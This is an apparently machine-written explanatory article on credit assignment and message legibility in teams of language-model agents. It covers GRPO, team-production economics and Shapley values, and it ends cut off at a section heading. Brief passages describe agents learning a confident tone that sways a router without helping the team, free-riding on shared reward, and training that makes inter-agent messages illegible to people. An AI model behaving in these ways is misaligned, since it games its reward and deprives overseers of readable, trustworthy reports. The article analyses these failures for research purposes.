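# Credit assignment and message fidelity in teams of language-model agents

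## How teams of language-model agents work and are trained

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps instead of answering once. It has a role, instructions and usually some tools. Developers increasingly assign several agents to one task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as multiple agents working together, each a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The agents divide the work, send each other text, and produce a single result, such as a repaired program or a proof.

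Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, step or message contributed to the team's joint result. Message fidelity is how well a message, on arrival, preserves the content of its source. The two are linked because an agent contributes to the result through its messages, and people judge that contribution largely by reading them.

### A software fault, from report to result

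In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out every order placed on the last day of the month. The report gets its orders from a function that takes a start date and an end date and stops at the beginning of the end date. The shop's refund program calls the same function and already allows for the early stop. The right repair is to change the dates that the sales report passes in. Changing the function itself is tempting because it would also fix the report, but it would break refunds.

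Three agents work on the job: a planner, a solver and a checker. Ordinary software called the harness gives each agent its prompt and carries out its tool calls, which are requests for actions outside the model, such as opening a file or running a program. The harness adds the output of each call to the agent's context, the text the model reads when it writes its next step. The harness starts the planner with the complaint and access to the shop's code. The planner searches the code, opens a dozen files, runs the report on sample data, and finds both the early stop and the refund program's reliance on it.

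The planner then makes the first handoff, the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. It writes a brief of a few sentences, and the harness puts the brief, but not the dozen files, into the solver's context. All three agents can access the code and the original complaint but share no other context, so anything else the solver knows from the planner's search comes from the brief. The solver edits the code, runs it, and hands its changes to the checker with a short summary. The checker runs tests. If one fails, the checker reports the failure to the solver in a third handoff, and the solver tries again. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a similar loop stops after three attempts.

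Once the checker approves the change, the harness runs a final set of tests that none of the agents has seen. The repair succeeds only if every test passes, so the outcome is a single bit. The work leading up to it can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

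Anthropic advises against dividing software work like this because planning, writing and testing one feature share too much context. In its experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic makes an exception for the checker, which can test a program without the history of how it was written. The division is still common. A second survey by the same author, Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists planner, executor and critic as one of six recurring patterns, and the handoffs in that pattern are easy to see.

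### Chains, parallel agents and orchestrators

The shop's team is a chain in which each agent works on what the previous agent hands over, with a loop at the end where the checker sends failures back. A chain is easy to follow, but a mistake in the planner's brief reaches every later agent.

When agents work in parallel, the system needs a way to decide whose output counts. A router may send each request to one specialist. Anthropic's example is a business system with separate agents for customer records, marketing and messaging, where poor routing gives poor results however good the specialists are. Alternatively, several agents may work on the same question and vote. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then each cast a vote. In the same research, 45 agents looked for security flaws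 in 15 open-source projects and shared a discussion forum, while a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits the task, starts other agents (its sub-agents) and combines what they return. To repair the shop's fault, it might start one sub-agent to read the report's code and another to look for other users of the function, then write the repair from their two summaries. Anthropic's research feature has a lead agent that plans a search and creates other agents to carry it out in parallel. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the code-editor company Cursor extends this idea into a tree. Planners split a goal and delegate the pieces, leaving all the code to workers, which do no planning. Some developers also train the orchestrator. In Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, creating a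 sub-agent is an action that training can make more or less likely, so the number of agents varies from run to run.

According to Zhang, production systems typically combine two or three of the six patterns. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts much the same arrangements into centralized, distributed and hybrid forms. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, named agents work in parallel and coordinate on a message board while a verifier checks their work. Choosing an arrangement does not guarantee coordination, though. When Anthropic asked swarms of agents to build a text-based game, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad every time. More broadly, Anthropic observed that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined input and output, but struggle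 when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

### The size of the teams

Publicly described teams grew quickly in 2026. Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model, then 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. These are the largest figures in Zhang's survey of orchestration, which covers material up to May. By July, Lin was describing a system built for hundreds of simultaneous agents, with peaks of around 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per second. Cursor's earlier swarm had peaked at roughly 1,000 commits an hour.

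*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database. An earlier Anthropic team of dozens of agents took 11 days with a researcher directing it, but the later team started with 47 lemmas already proved in that effort.

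A team's work can be scored with a single number, however many agents it has. Cursor had its swarm rebuild the database program SQLite from the documentation alone, and scored the whole swarm by the percentage of a held-out test suite that the result passed. Teams are also more expensive to run than single agents. Anthropic found in its tests that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Zhang estimates that most published work on training teams uses runs of 10 to 100 steps, far shorter than the runs that Moonshot describes.

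### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from probabilities set by its parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters according to a score for the model's output, called the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual loop, in which the model answers prompts, a second model scores the answers, and an optimizer slightly changes the first model's parameters in response. The loop then repeats. Programming suits this method because tests can supply the reward without a second model. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a compiler to check the model's programs against prepared test cases. The shop's hidden tests could be used the same way, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

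The algorithms most common in this phase of training belong to one family, policy gradient methods, as *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) notes. "Policy" is the field's word for the model under training. For any answer that the model has written, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that this answer becomes more likely. The policy gradient is the average of those directions, each multiplied by its answer's reward:

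∇J = average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, R(y) is the reward for y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. Training takes a small step along ∇J, samples new answers and repeats.

The recipe is noisy when it uses raw rewards. Suppose a good answer earns 11 and a poor one 10. Training strongly reinforces whichever answers the model samples, and chance in the sampling can outweigh the one-point difference. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward for that prompt. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. With a baseline of 10.5, the good answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the poor one −0.5. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) states that a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average and can greatly reduce its variance.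 The average is unchanged because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so an equal push on every answer cancels out.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains another model to predict it, usually one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does away with the extra model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, takes their average reward as the baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

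advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries to fix the shop's fault four times and only the first attempt passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. In the basic version, every token gets the advantage of its whole attempt. If a failed attempt opened the right file and then mistyped one name, the tokens that opened the file also get −0.58.

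If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to rare successes. A lone success in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek-AI used, would get +3.87, compared with +1.73 in the group of four. Without the division, these figures would be 0.94 and 0.75. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to reduce bias.

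For a team, an attempt is the whole run of planner, solver and checker. The simplest training rule, shared reward, gives all three agents the team's reward unchanged. This is a noisy signal for each agent. Moonshot adds reward terms aimed at the orchestrator's own decisions.

### Contribution, fidelity and legibility

A pass or a failure doesn't show what each agent contributed to the result. Zhang's survey of credit assignment starts from this problem, that a reward for the outcome gives little information about which token, tool call or agent caused it. A pass or a failure also doesn't show whether a message still carries the content of its source or whether a person can read it.

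Fidelity covers only the first half of that second question. The other half is legibility, or how well a person reading a message can tell what it means to the agents. A message can have either without the other. Suppose the planner's brief reads "Include orders placed on the last day of the month." Anyone can follow it, but it has lost the warning about refunds. Now suppose the brief reads "end-incl rpt; rfd frz", and the solver correctly fixes the report and leaves refunds alone. The brief has kept both instructions, but the shop's owner could not tell that from reading it. Training can make text less legible without anyone intending it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model, trained on correct answers and a fixed format, that sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

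Lost content can also misdirect blame. In the earlier example where the brief lacks its warning, the solver follows the brief and changes the shared function. Neither the original complaint nor the solver's summary mentions refunds, so the checker tests only the sales report, finds the last day's orders in place and approves the change. One of the hidden tests covers refunds and fails, and the run scores 0.

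The fault arose when the planner turned its working notes into a brief. The notes recorded the refund problem correctly, but the brief left out a sentence that would probably have led the same solver to make the right repair. A reader could instead blame the solver, which wrote the faulty lines, or the checker, which approved the broken program, and think the planner least at fault because its notes were correct. The solver is partly at fault, because a careful engineer would have checked what else used the function before changing it, though how much this counts against the solver depends on what one expects of it.

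In a three-agent chain, a person can compare the notes with the brief by hand. This is harder in longer runs. Qi and colleagues describe how a single invented fact or misrouted message can pass through successive rounds and cause further failures until the original cause is obscure. Shorthand also makes faults harder to trace. If the failed run's brief had read "end-incl; rfd std", an investigator could not have told whether it included the warning about refunds, and so could not have determined whether the fault occurred before or after the handoff.

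## Why a shared result does not show who earned it

### The economics of team production

Economists have studied this problem in human teams. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men loading heavy cargo into trucks. The men lift each piece together, so the total weight loaded in a day does not show how much each contributed.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) worked out what this means for pay. Suppose two partners split their firm's revenue equally. An extra hour of work by either one brings in $30 and takes effort that the partner values at $20. The hour is worth working, but whoever works it keeps only $15, so neither partner does. No split would make the extra hour worthwhile for both partners, because each would need at least two-thirds of the revenue to keep $20 of the extra $30.

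*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, proves the general result that if pay can depend only on total output and the members divide exactly what they produce, at least one member gains by departing from the efficient level of effort under any sharing rule. When output falls slightly, nobody can tell who slacked, so each member's pay has to fall by enough to deter that member from slacking. In a team of n people, those cuts add up to roughly n times the lost output, but a rule that pays out exactly the output can cut total pay only by the amount lost.

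The difficulty goes away if the team can discard some of its money. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed bonus, worth more than their effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Holmstrom concluded that teams need a principal who can run a scheme whose payments do not add up to the output. This solution assumes that members do not mind risk, and Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that it can fail when they do.

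Another solution is to measure more than one dimension of the output. *Joint Production in Teams*, a later discussion paper, shows that a rule that divides exactly the whole output among the workers can generally achieve efficient effort if the output has enough separate dimensions. With three workers who each choose only how hard to work, two measures are enough. More are needed as each worker's choice gains dimensions, which makes this solution less promising for agents whose choice is a long text.

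In training, unlike payroll, a reward is only a number, so a developer can credit every agent with the full amount instead of dividing it. This is like paying each partner the full $30 for an extra hour, in which case both would work it. Language models also have no reason to save effort unless the developer penalizes token use. Zhang nonetheless lists free-riding, in which an agent contributes little but still receives the team's reward, among the known failures of shared reward. Training largely removes the conflict over pay, but, as with the loaders, the total still does not show who did what.

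### One reward for several agents

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, formalize this difficulty for any team in which agents write outputs, some mechanism turns those outputs into one final answer, and only that answer earns a reward. In their theory, the shop's planner, solver and checker are a chain of layers with one agent in each. A pool of solvers that feeds a router is a single layer of agents that do not see each other's work.

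Their first result uses two agents that each write 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The reward is the number the system outputs. One system always outputs agent 1's number, and another always outputs agent 2's. Agent 1 fully determines the reward in the first system and has no effect on it in the second. But both systems earn a reward of 1 half the time, so no formula that takes only the distribution of rewards as input can distinguish them.

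A log that pairs each reward with what both agents wrote would show which agent earned it, since the reward would match that agent's number every time. For the coins, a few dozen runs are plenty. Identifying the agent is much harder when the outputs are pages of text that never repeat.

Shared reward gives every agent the same reward without working out who earned it, and on average this works. If the planner writes a good brief and the solver then mistypes a name, training makes the good brief less likely. In other runs the solver gets lucky after a poor brief, and training makes that brief more likely. Over enough runs these accidents cancel, leaving the true effect of the planner's writing on the team's expected reward. Ben-Gal and Tong call a training signal with this property gradient-correct.

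Sharing a reward adds noise to each agent's update, and the noise grows with the size of the team. Suppose nine agents each independently add one point to the team's reward with probability one half. Each agent accounts for one ninth of the variance in the reward. The other eight ninths come from random variation in the other agents' contributions, and under shared reward all of it enters that agent's update.

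### Paying only the selected agent

When a router picks one answer from several, a winner-take-all rule rewards only the agent that wrote it. No agent gets praise or blame for answers it did not write, but Ben-Gal and Tong show that the rule trains agents towards the wrong goal.

In their example, a router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward with agent 1 present minus the reward if the router had only agent 2's answer to use.

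| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Team's average reward | Winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

If both answers are right, the team earns 1 with or without agent 1, so agent 1 contributes nothing. Winner-take-all still gives it 0.8, all of it taken from agent 2, which would have earned 1 alone and now earns 0.2. If only agent 1 is right, the team would earn nothing without it, so its reward matches its contribution. If only agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence lowers the team's expected reward from 1 to 0.2, so agent 1 should get −0.8 but gets 0. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2.

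Excess reward alone does not distort training, because a constant bonus has no effect on the gradient. If the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 regardless of what the agents write, agent 1 cannot change how much reward it takes from agent 2, and winner-take-all is unbiased. Winner-take-all can distort training when the router's choice depends on the answers. Suppose both answers are right, and a more confident tone raises agent 1's chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9. The team's reward is still 1, but agent 1's expected reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while agent 2's falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so training reinforces a change of tone that did nothing for the team.

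Ben-Gal and Tong's theorem puts this in terms of gradients. The team's expected reward is the sum of what each agent expects to earn by being selected. Winner-take-all moves each agent's parameters in exactly the direction that raises its own term and ignores the effect on the others:

bias for agent i = −∇ᵢ (expected reward that the other agents earn by being selected)

How much this matters depends on the router. If the router reliably scores better answers higher, Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, under some further conditions, the bias exaggerates the push towards better answers but does not reverse it. An agent trained this way still improves, though it also gets credit for cases that other agents would have handled anyway. The problem is worse if a confident tone can sway the router, because winning selection is then no longer the same as helping the team.

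They also warn that winner-take-all can favour risky answers over good safe ones. In one version of their construction, agent 2's answer is worth 0.5, and agent 1 chooses between an answer worth 0.5 for certain and a gamble worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The router is more likely to pick the more valuable answer. Agent 1 earns 0.25 on average with the safe answer and 0.31 with the gamble. But the team's expected reward also rises, from 0.50 to 0.56, because the router rejects many of the gambles that fail. The example therefore shows that winner-take-all rewards risk, but not that the risk harms the team.

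### Why one number per agent is not enough

People usually want credit as a list with one number for each agent. Ideally, adding up the credits of any subgroup would give the value of that subgroup. Suppose a solver working alone repairs 40% of faults, a checker working alone repairs none because it only runs tests, and together they repair 70%. The two solo results force the credits to be 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.4 instead of 0.7. The missing 0.3 exists only when the agents work together, so adding any of it to either agent's credit would contradict that agent's solo result.

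Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such a list exists only if each agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. What a checker adds depends on the solver whose mistakes it catches, so almost any useful team fails this condition.

Their remedy is to let an agent's contribution depend on who is already there:

contribution of i to group S = value of S with i − value of S

The solver contributes 0.4 to an empty team and 0.7 to a team that already has the checker. The checker contributes 0 to an empty team and 0.3 to one that already has the solver. The contributions add up to 0.7 whether the solver joins first (0.4 + 0.3) or the checker does (0 + 0.7). Ben-Gal and Tong show that, for any number of agents, the change in the team's result when each agent joins is the only measure of contribution that adds up to the full team's result in every order.

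Giving each agent a single number requires choosing one of these contributions or averaging them. Leave-one-out credit is the drop in value when one agent leaves the full team. It gives the solver 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 and the checker 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. These add up to 1.0, more than the team's 0.7, because both agents get full credit for the 0.3 that requires both of them.

The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Two agents can assemble in two orders:

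solver = (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55

checker = (0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.15

These sum to 0.70, the value of the whole team. For n agents, Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the formula

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over all groups S that include agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v is a group's value. The fraction is the share of possible joining orders in which the other members of S all join before agent i and everyone outside S joins after it. No other rule meets all three of the following conditions. First, credits add up to the team's value, and agents that never make a difference get none. Second, interchangeable agents get equal credit. Third, an agent's credit for two tasks together is the sum of its credits for each.

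Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value differ most when agents can stand in for one another. In Shapley's example, a pair of gloves sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. Two people each hold a right glove and a third holds a left glove. Leave-one-out credit gives the right-glove owners nothing, since either can replace the other, and gives the left-glove owner the full dollar. The Shapley value gives the right-glove owners about $0.17 each and the left-glove owner about $0.67. Removing both right-glove owners because they received no credit would leave no pairs to sell. Similarly, if two solvers usually find the same repair, a developer who relied on leave-one-out credit could remove both and lose the repair.

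Ben-Gal and Tong's result applies to the Shapley value too. The solver's credit is 0.55, but a solver alone succeeds 40% of the time, so the credits add up to the full team's value but don't match what smaller teams achieve. They also depend on teams that nobody would run. The checker gets 0.15 instead of 0.3 because half the weight in its average goes to the order in which it arrives first and has nothing to check. Someone who thinks that order is irrelevant could reasonably give the checker the full 0.3, but would then have to take 0.15 from the solver.

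### Removing an agent or averaging over what it might have said

All of these calculations require a value for a team with some agents missing, and an agent can be missing in two senses. With removal, the rest of the system runs without the agent. With retention, a term from Ben-Gal and Tong, the agent keeps its place, but the calculation ignores what it wrote and averages over everything it might have written under its current policy.

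Removal and retention can give very different results in the router example. Assume that the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and that agent 1 is right half the time. When both agents are right, removal gives agent 1 a contribution of 0, because agent 2 would have succeeded alone. Retention compares agent 1's right answer with its usual performance and gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. When only agent 1 is right, removal gives 0.8 and retention still gives 0.4.

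Removal measures whether the team needs the agent, while retention measures whether the agent did better than it usually does. Every agent's retention contributions therefore average zero. A checker that works flawlessly in every run would get zero each time, so retention can't show which agents to keep. Removal can guide that choice, but only if the system still works without the agent. It is easy to delete one candidate from a router's list, but deleting the solver from the shop's chain leaves the checker with nothing to check, and in many pipelines the program would stop.

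Retention is always defined, and in a chain the agents' contributions add up to the total change in the chance of success. Suppose the shop's team passes its hidden tests 60% of the time on faults like the missing orders. The chance of passing falls to 10% after the planner writes the brief without the refund warning, to 2% after the solver changes the shared function, and to 0 after the checker approves the change. The planner's contribution is −0.50, the solver's −0.08 and the checker's −0.02, for a total of −0.60.

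Most of the blame falls on the brief in these invented figures only because they compare each agent with its own habits. A solver that never checks who else uses a function gets almost no blame for failing to check this time. With a more careful solver, the expected success rate after the bad brief would have been higher, and the same lapse would have lowered it far more. Judging the solver by the standard of a good engineer requires a different comparison, such as swapping in a better solver.

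### Which signals are safe to train on

A measure of an agent's contribution can fairly describe what happened and still be a bad training signal. Ben-Gal and Tong's test for a safe training signal extends the baseline rule used in single-agent training. Subtracting an amount from an agent's reward does not change the agent's expected gradient, as long as the amount does not depend on the agent's own output. The amount can depend on what agents working in parallel wrote, because it is constant for any fixed set of their answers and so cancels out like an ordinary baseline.

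The baseline does not have to be accurate, since even an untrained model's guess leaves the expected gradient unchanged, though it may add noise. But the baseline must not depend on the agent's output, even indirectly. The planner's baseline cannot use the solver's code, because the code depends on the planner's brief. Winner-take-all breaks the same rule because it amounts to subtracting whatever the team earned when the router picked another agent, and an agent can change that amount by writing an answer that the router prefers.

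Leave-one-out removal passes the test, because the reward the others would have earned without an agent cannot depend on what that agent wrote. All retention contributions also pass. Removal contributions to smaller groups may fail, which is a problem for a Shapley value that a developer calculates by deleting agents. Half the weight in the solver's average falls on a system with no checker, so training would partly prepare the solver to work alone.

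All gradient-correct signals have the same expected gradient, so the only reason to prefer one over another for training is noise. For signals that consist of the reward minus a baseline, plus any random error that averages to zero, Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise into three parts:

gradient noise = floor + E[ω̄ (β − B\*)²] + E[ω ζ²]

E is the average over runs. The floor is noise that no signal of this kind can remove. In the middle term, β is the baseline in use and B\* is the best possible one, so the term grows as β moves away from B\*. In the last term, ζ is the randomness left in the signal after every agent in the layer has written its output, such as the router's random choice or the error in an estimate. The weight ω measures how strongly an output would move the agent's parameters, and ω̄ is its average for the prompt.

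Suppose each agent in the two-agent router with fixed probabilities is right half the time. The best baseline for agent 1 is then 0.6 when agent 2 is right and 0.4 when agent 2 is wrong, which is also the retention baseline. Without the common factor ω̄, the middle term is 0.26 for plain shared reward, which subtracts nothing, and 0.16 for exact removal, which subtracts 1 or 0. It is only 0.01 when the prompt's average reward of 0.5 is subtracted. In this small team, the ordinary single-agent baseline is therefore much better for training than exact removal, even though exact removal truly measures agent 1's contribution.

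Larger teams can reverse the order. With the nine agents that each add a point half the time, the average reward is 4.5, and using it as the baseline leaves a middle term of 2. Removal subtracts the points the other eight agents actually scored, which leaves 0.25. Ben-Gal and Tong's training runs fit this pattern. Agents learned faster from a removal signal than from shared reward in teams of nine, but not in teams of three. The formula does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

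### What language models add

Language-model teams are in some ways easier to study than human ones. Workers in Holmstrom's model can hide their effort, whereas a harness can record every token an agent writes. A developer can also run the same team again on the same task, which no employer can do. But a record of everything an agent wrote does not show what difference the agent made, and the methods for measuring that difference were built for simpler agents.

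One obstacle is the number of actions an agent can choose from. Zhang describes a classical method called COMA, which compares the team's return with the return averaged over one agent's possible actions. Computing that average is practical for a game character with a handful of moves, but a message of only 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A developer can therefore only sample a few alternatives or train another model to predict the average.

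Reruns also use many tokens. Nine agents form 512 possible subgroups. At 131,000 tokens a run, the figure cited earlier for one set-up on real software faults, running each subgroup once would take about 67 million tokens for one task. One run per subgroup is also too few. Even with 100 runs, a measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, almost a third of the checker's 15-point Shapley value.

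Zhang argues that when one final reward covers every decision equally, the effect of any single decision becomes harder to tell from noise as the run grows. The argument is informal, with no proof and no estimate of how quickly this happens. The problem is most worrying when one message matters far more than the rest. In Zhang's example, a critic saves a 1,500-step run by warning that a plan will not work, but uniform credit gives that warning the same weight as routine chatter. Developers could add separate credit for messages, agents and the orchestrator's decisions, but then the same warning might earn credit several times. Zhang found no method that divides a reward exactly across these levels.

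The Shapley value assumes a fixed list of players, but an orchestrator may decide to start three sub-agents in one run and 40 in the next. As of May 2026, Zhang considered extending the Shapley value to such teams an open problem.

Crediting the orchestrator for starting a sub-agent is even harder, because a log shows only the choice it made. Comparing runs with and without extra sub-agents can mislead, because if an orchestrator asks for help mainly on hard tasks, the runs with more sub-agents will fail more often even if the help was useful every time. A fair comparison requires trying both choices from the same point in the same run, or making strong assumptions about what the other choice would have led to. The decision not to start a sub-agent leaves even less to examine, and Zhang found no method that assigns credit for it.

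## Training every agent on the team's result

Several published methods train teams with a shared reward and use GRPO's comparison between attempts at the same task. They differ mainly in how they handle agents that play different roles and act different numbers of times.

### Comparing whole-team attempts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built one of the plainest versions, multi-agent GRPO or MAGRPO. Each agent has its own prompt and writes a group of responses to it. The system joins the first response from every agent into one team attempt, the second responses into another, and so on, then scores each attempt as a whole. If the task takes several turns, each attempt continues with its own history. The advantage at each turn is

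advantage of attempt g = reward that g earns from this turn on − group average of the same quantity

Every agent gets this number for what it wrote in that turn of attempt g. MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In the coding experiments, one agent wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function, and in the single-turn version neither saw the other's work. Suppose they make four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Both agents get +0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others, even if one of them wrote its function correctly in those attempts.

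The pair still learned to coordinate. On problems chosen because they divide well, the two 3-billion-parameter models passed 40% of the tests before training and 71% after. A single 7-billion-parameter model passed 63% before training and 67% after. On a standard set of problems, many of them hard to divide, the trained pair passed 62% and the untrained single model passed 65%. Liu and colleagues also trained pairs to write summaries, and the score rose from 23% to 95% of the maximum. But the reward was based on lengths, shared vocabulary and transition words, so the score is weak evidence that the summaries were good.

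Later work still uses the scheme. *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses MAGRPO as one of its baselines. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large teams without a central controller, tests a GRPO method that gives every local decision in a run the advantage computed for the whole team run.

### When agents act a different number of times

In MAGRPO, all the agents answer together in every turn, but many teams do not work this way. For example, the shop's checker might send a repair back twice in one attempt and approve it immediately in the next, and an orchestrator might call a sub-agent once or ten times.

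This makes it unclear which outputs to compare. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) points out that GRPO assumes a group consists of answers to the same prompt, but in a team the prompts differ by role and turn. In four attempts at the shop's fault, the solver gets four different briefs. A solver that happens to get a clear brief will tend to score above the group average whatever it does, which adds noise to its training.

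Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, handled uneven numbers of calls with a method called M-GRPO. Their system has a main agent that plans and answers, and a sub-agent that searches the web on request. They run the system eight times on each question. The main agent's eight attempts form an ordinary GRPO group. For the sub-agent, they fix the number of calls per run at eight, copying calls at random when a run has too few and dropping some at random when it has too many. The sub-agent's group therefore always has 64 members, and they compute its average and standard deviation from all 64. As a result, each call in a run with two calls counts about four times as much as each call in a run with eight.

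The sub-agent's reward is only partly shared. Correct format has a weight of 0.1, the correctness of the main agent's final answer 0.4, and another language model's rating of the sub-agent's own work 0.5. Hong and colleagues argue that putting more weight on the final answer would penalize the sub-agent for the main agent's mistakes even when its searches were good, and that putting more on the rating would teach it to earn high ratings without helping the team. They did not vary these weights in their experiments, so they have only this argument to support their choice.

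On three web research benchmarks, training both agents worked better than training the main agent alone. Hong and colleagues did not compare their mixed reward with a purely shared one, so the experiments show that training the sub-agent helps, but not how much of the gain came from including the team's result in the reward.

### One scale for unlike agents

All the agents in a run get the same reward, but their reward distributions can differ across runs because some act mainly in runs that go well and others mainly in runs that go badly. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dr. MAS* that GRPO can become unstable when it normalizes all the agents' rewards with the same mean and standard deviation.

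Suppose a team answers the same question eight times and gets six answers right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.58 to every output in a right run and −1.73 to every output in a wrong one. The team's search agent acts only when evidence is missing. It acts once in each of two right runs and three times in each of the two wrong runs, so six of its eight outputs come from wrong runs.

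| Search agent's outputs | Number | Advantage on the team's scale | Advantage on its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| In right runs | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| In wrong runs | 6 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| Average advantage | | −1.15 | 0 |
| Average squared advantage | | 2.33 | 1 |

On the team's scale, training pushes down most of what the search agent writes, and pushes hard. As with any badly chosen baseline, the updates become larger and noisier. Feng and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of agent k's gradient grows in proportion to

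(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

plus a correction that they found was usually small. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the team's runs, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities over agent k's own outputs. For the search agent the ratio is (0.1875 + 0.25) / 0.1875 = 2.33.

The proposed remedy is to use μₖ and σₖ for agent k, which sets the ratio to 1. This takes almost no extra computation because the rewards have already been collected. It changes nothing for an agent that acts the same number of times in every run, since that agent's average equals the team's. The reward is also still shared, so if one of the six searches in the wrong runs was excellent, it gets −0.58 like the other five.

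Feng and colleagues tested the remedy on a solver and verifier for mathematics and on a three-agent team for web search. In some runs all the agents were the same model with different prompts, and in others each agent had its own parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts at each question and then over the benchmarks.

| Task and model size | Parameters | Single agent | Team, one scale | Team, own scales |
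|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | common | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | common | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | common | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3B | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | common | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7B | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

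The reported gains of 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for search are relative. In percentage points they are 3.2 and 5.3. Most of the search gain comes from the last row, where the team trained on one scale learned to stop calling its search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the oversized updates. Without that row, the average gain on search is 1.8 points. The remedy therefore helps a little in most cases and occasionally prevents a serious failure, which seems worthwhile for a change that needs no extra runs.

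### An agent that stopped contributing

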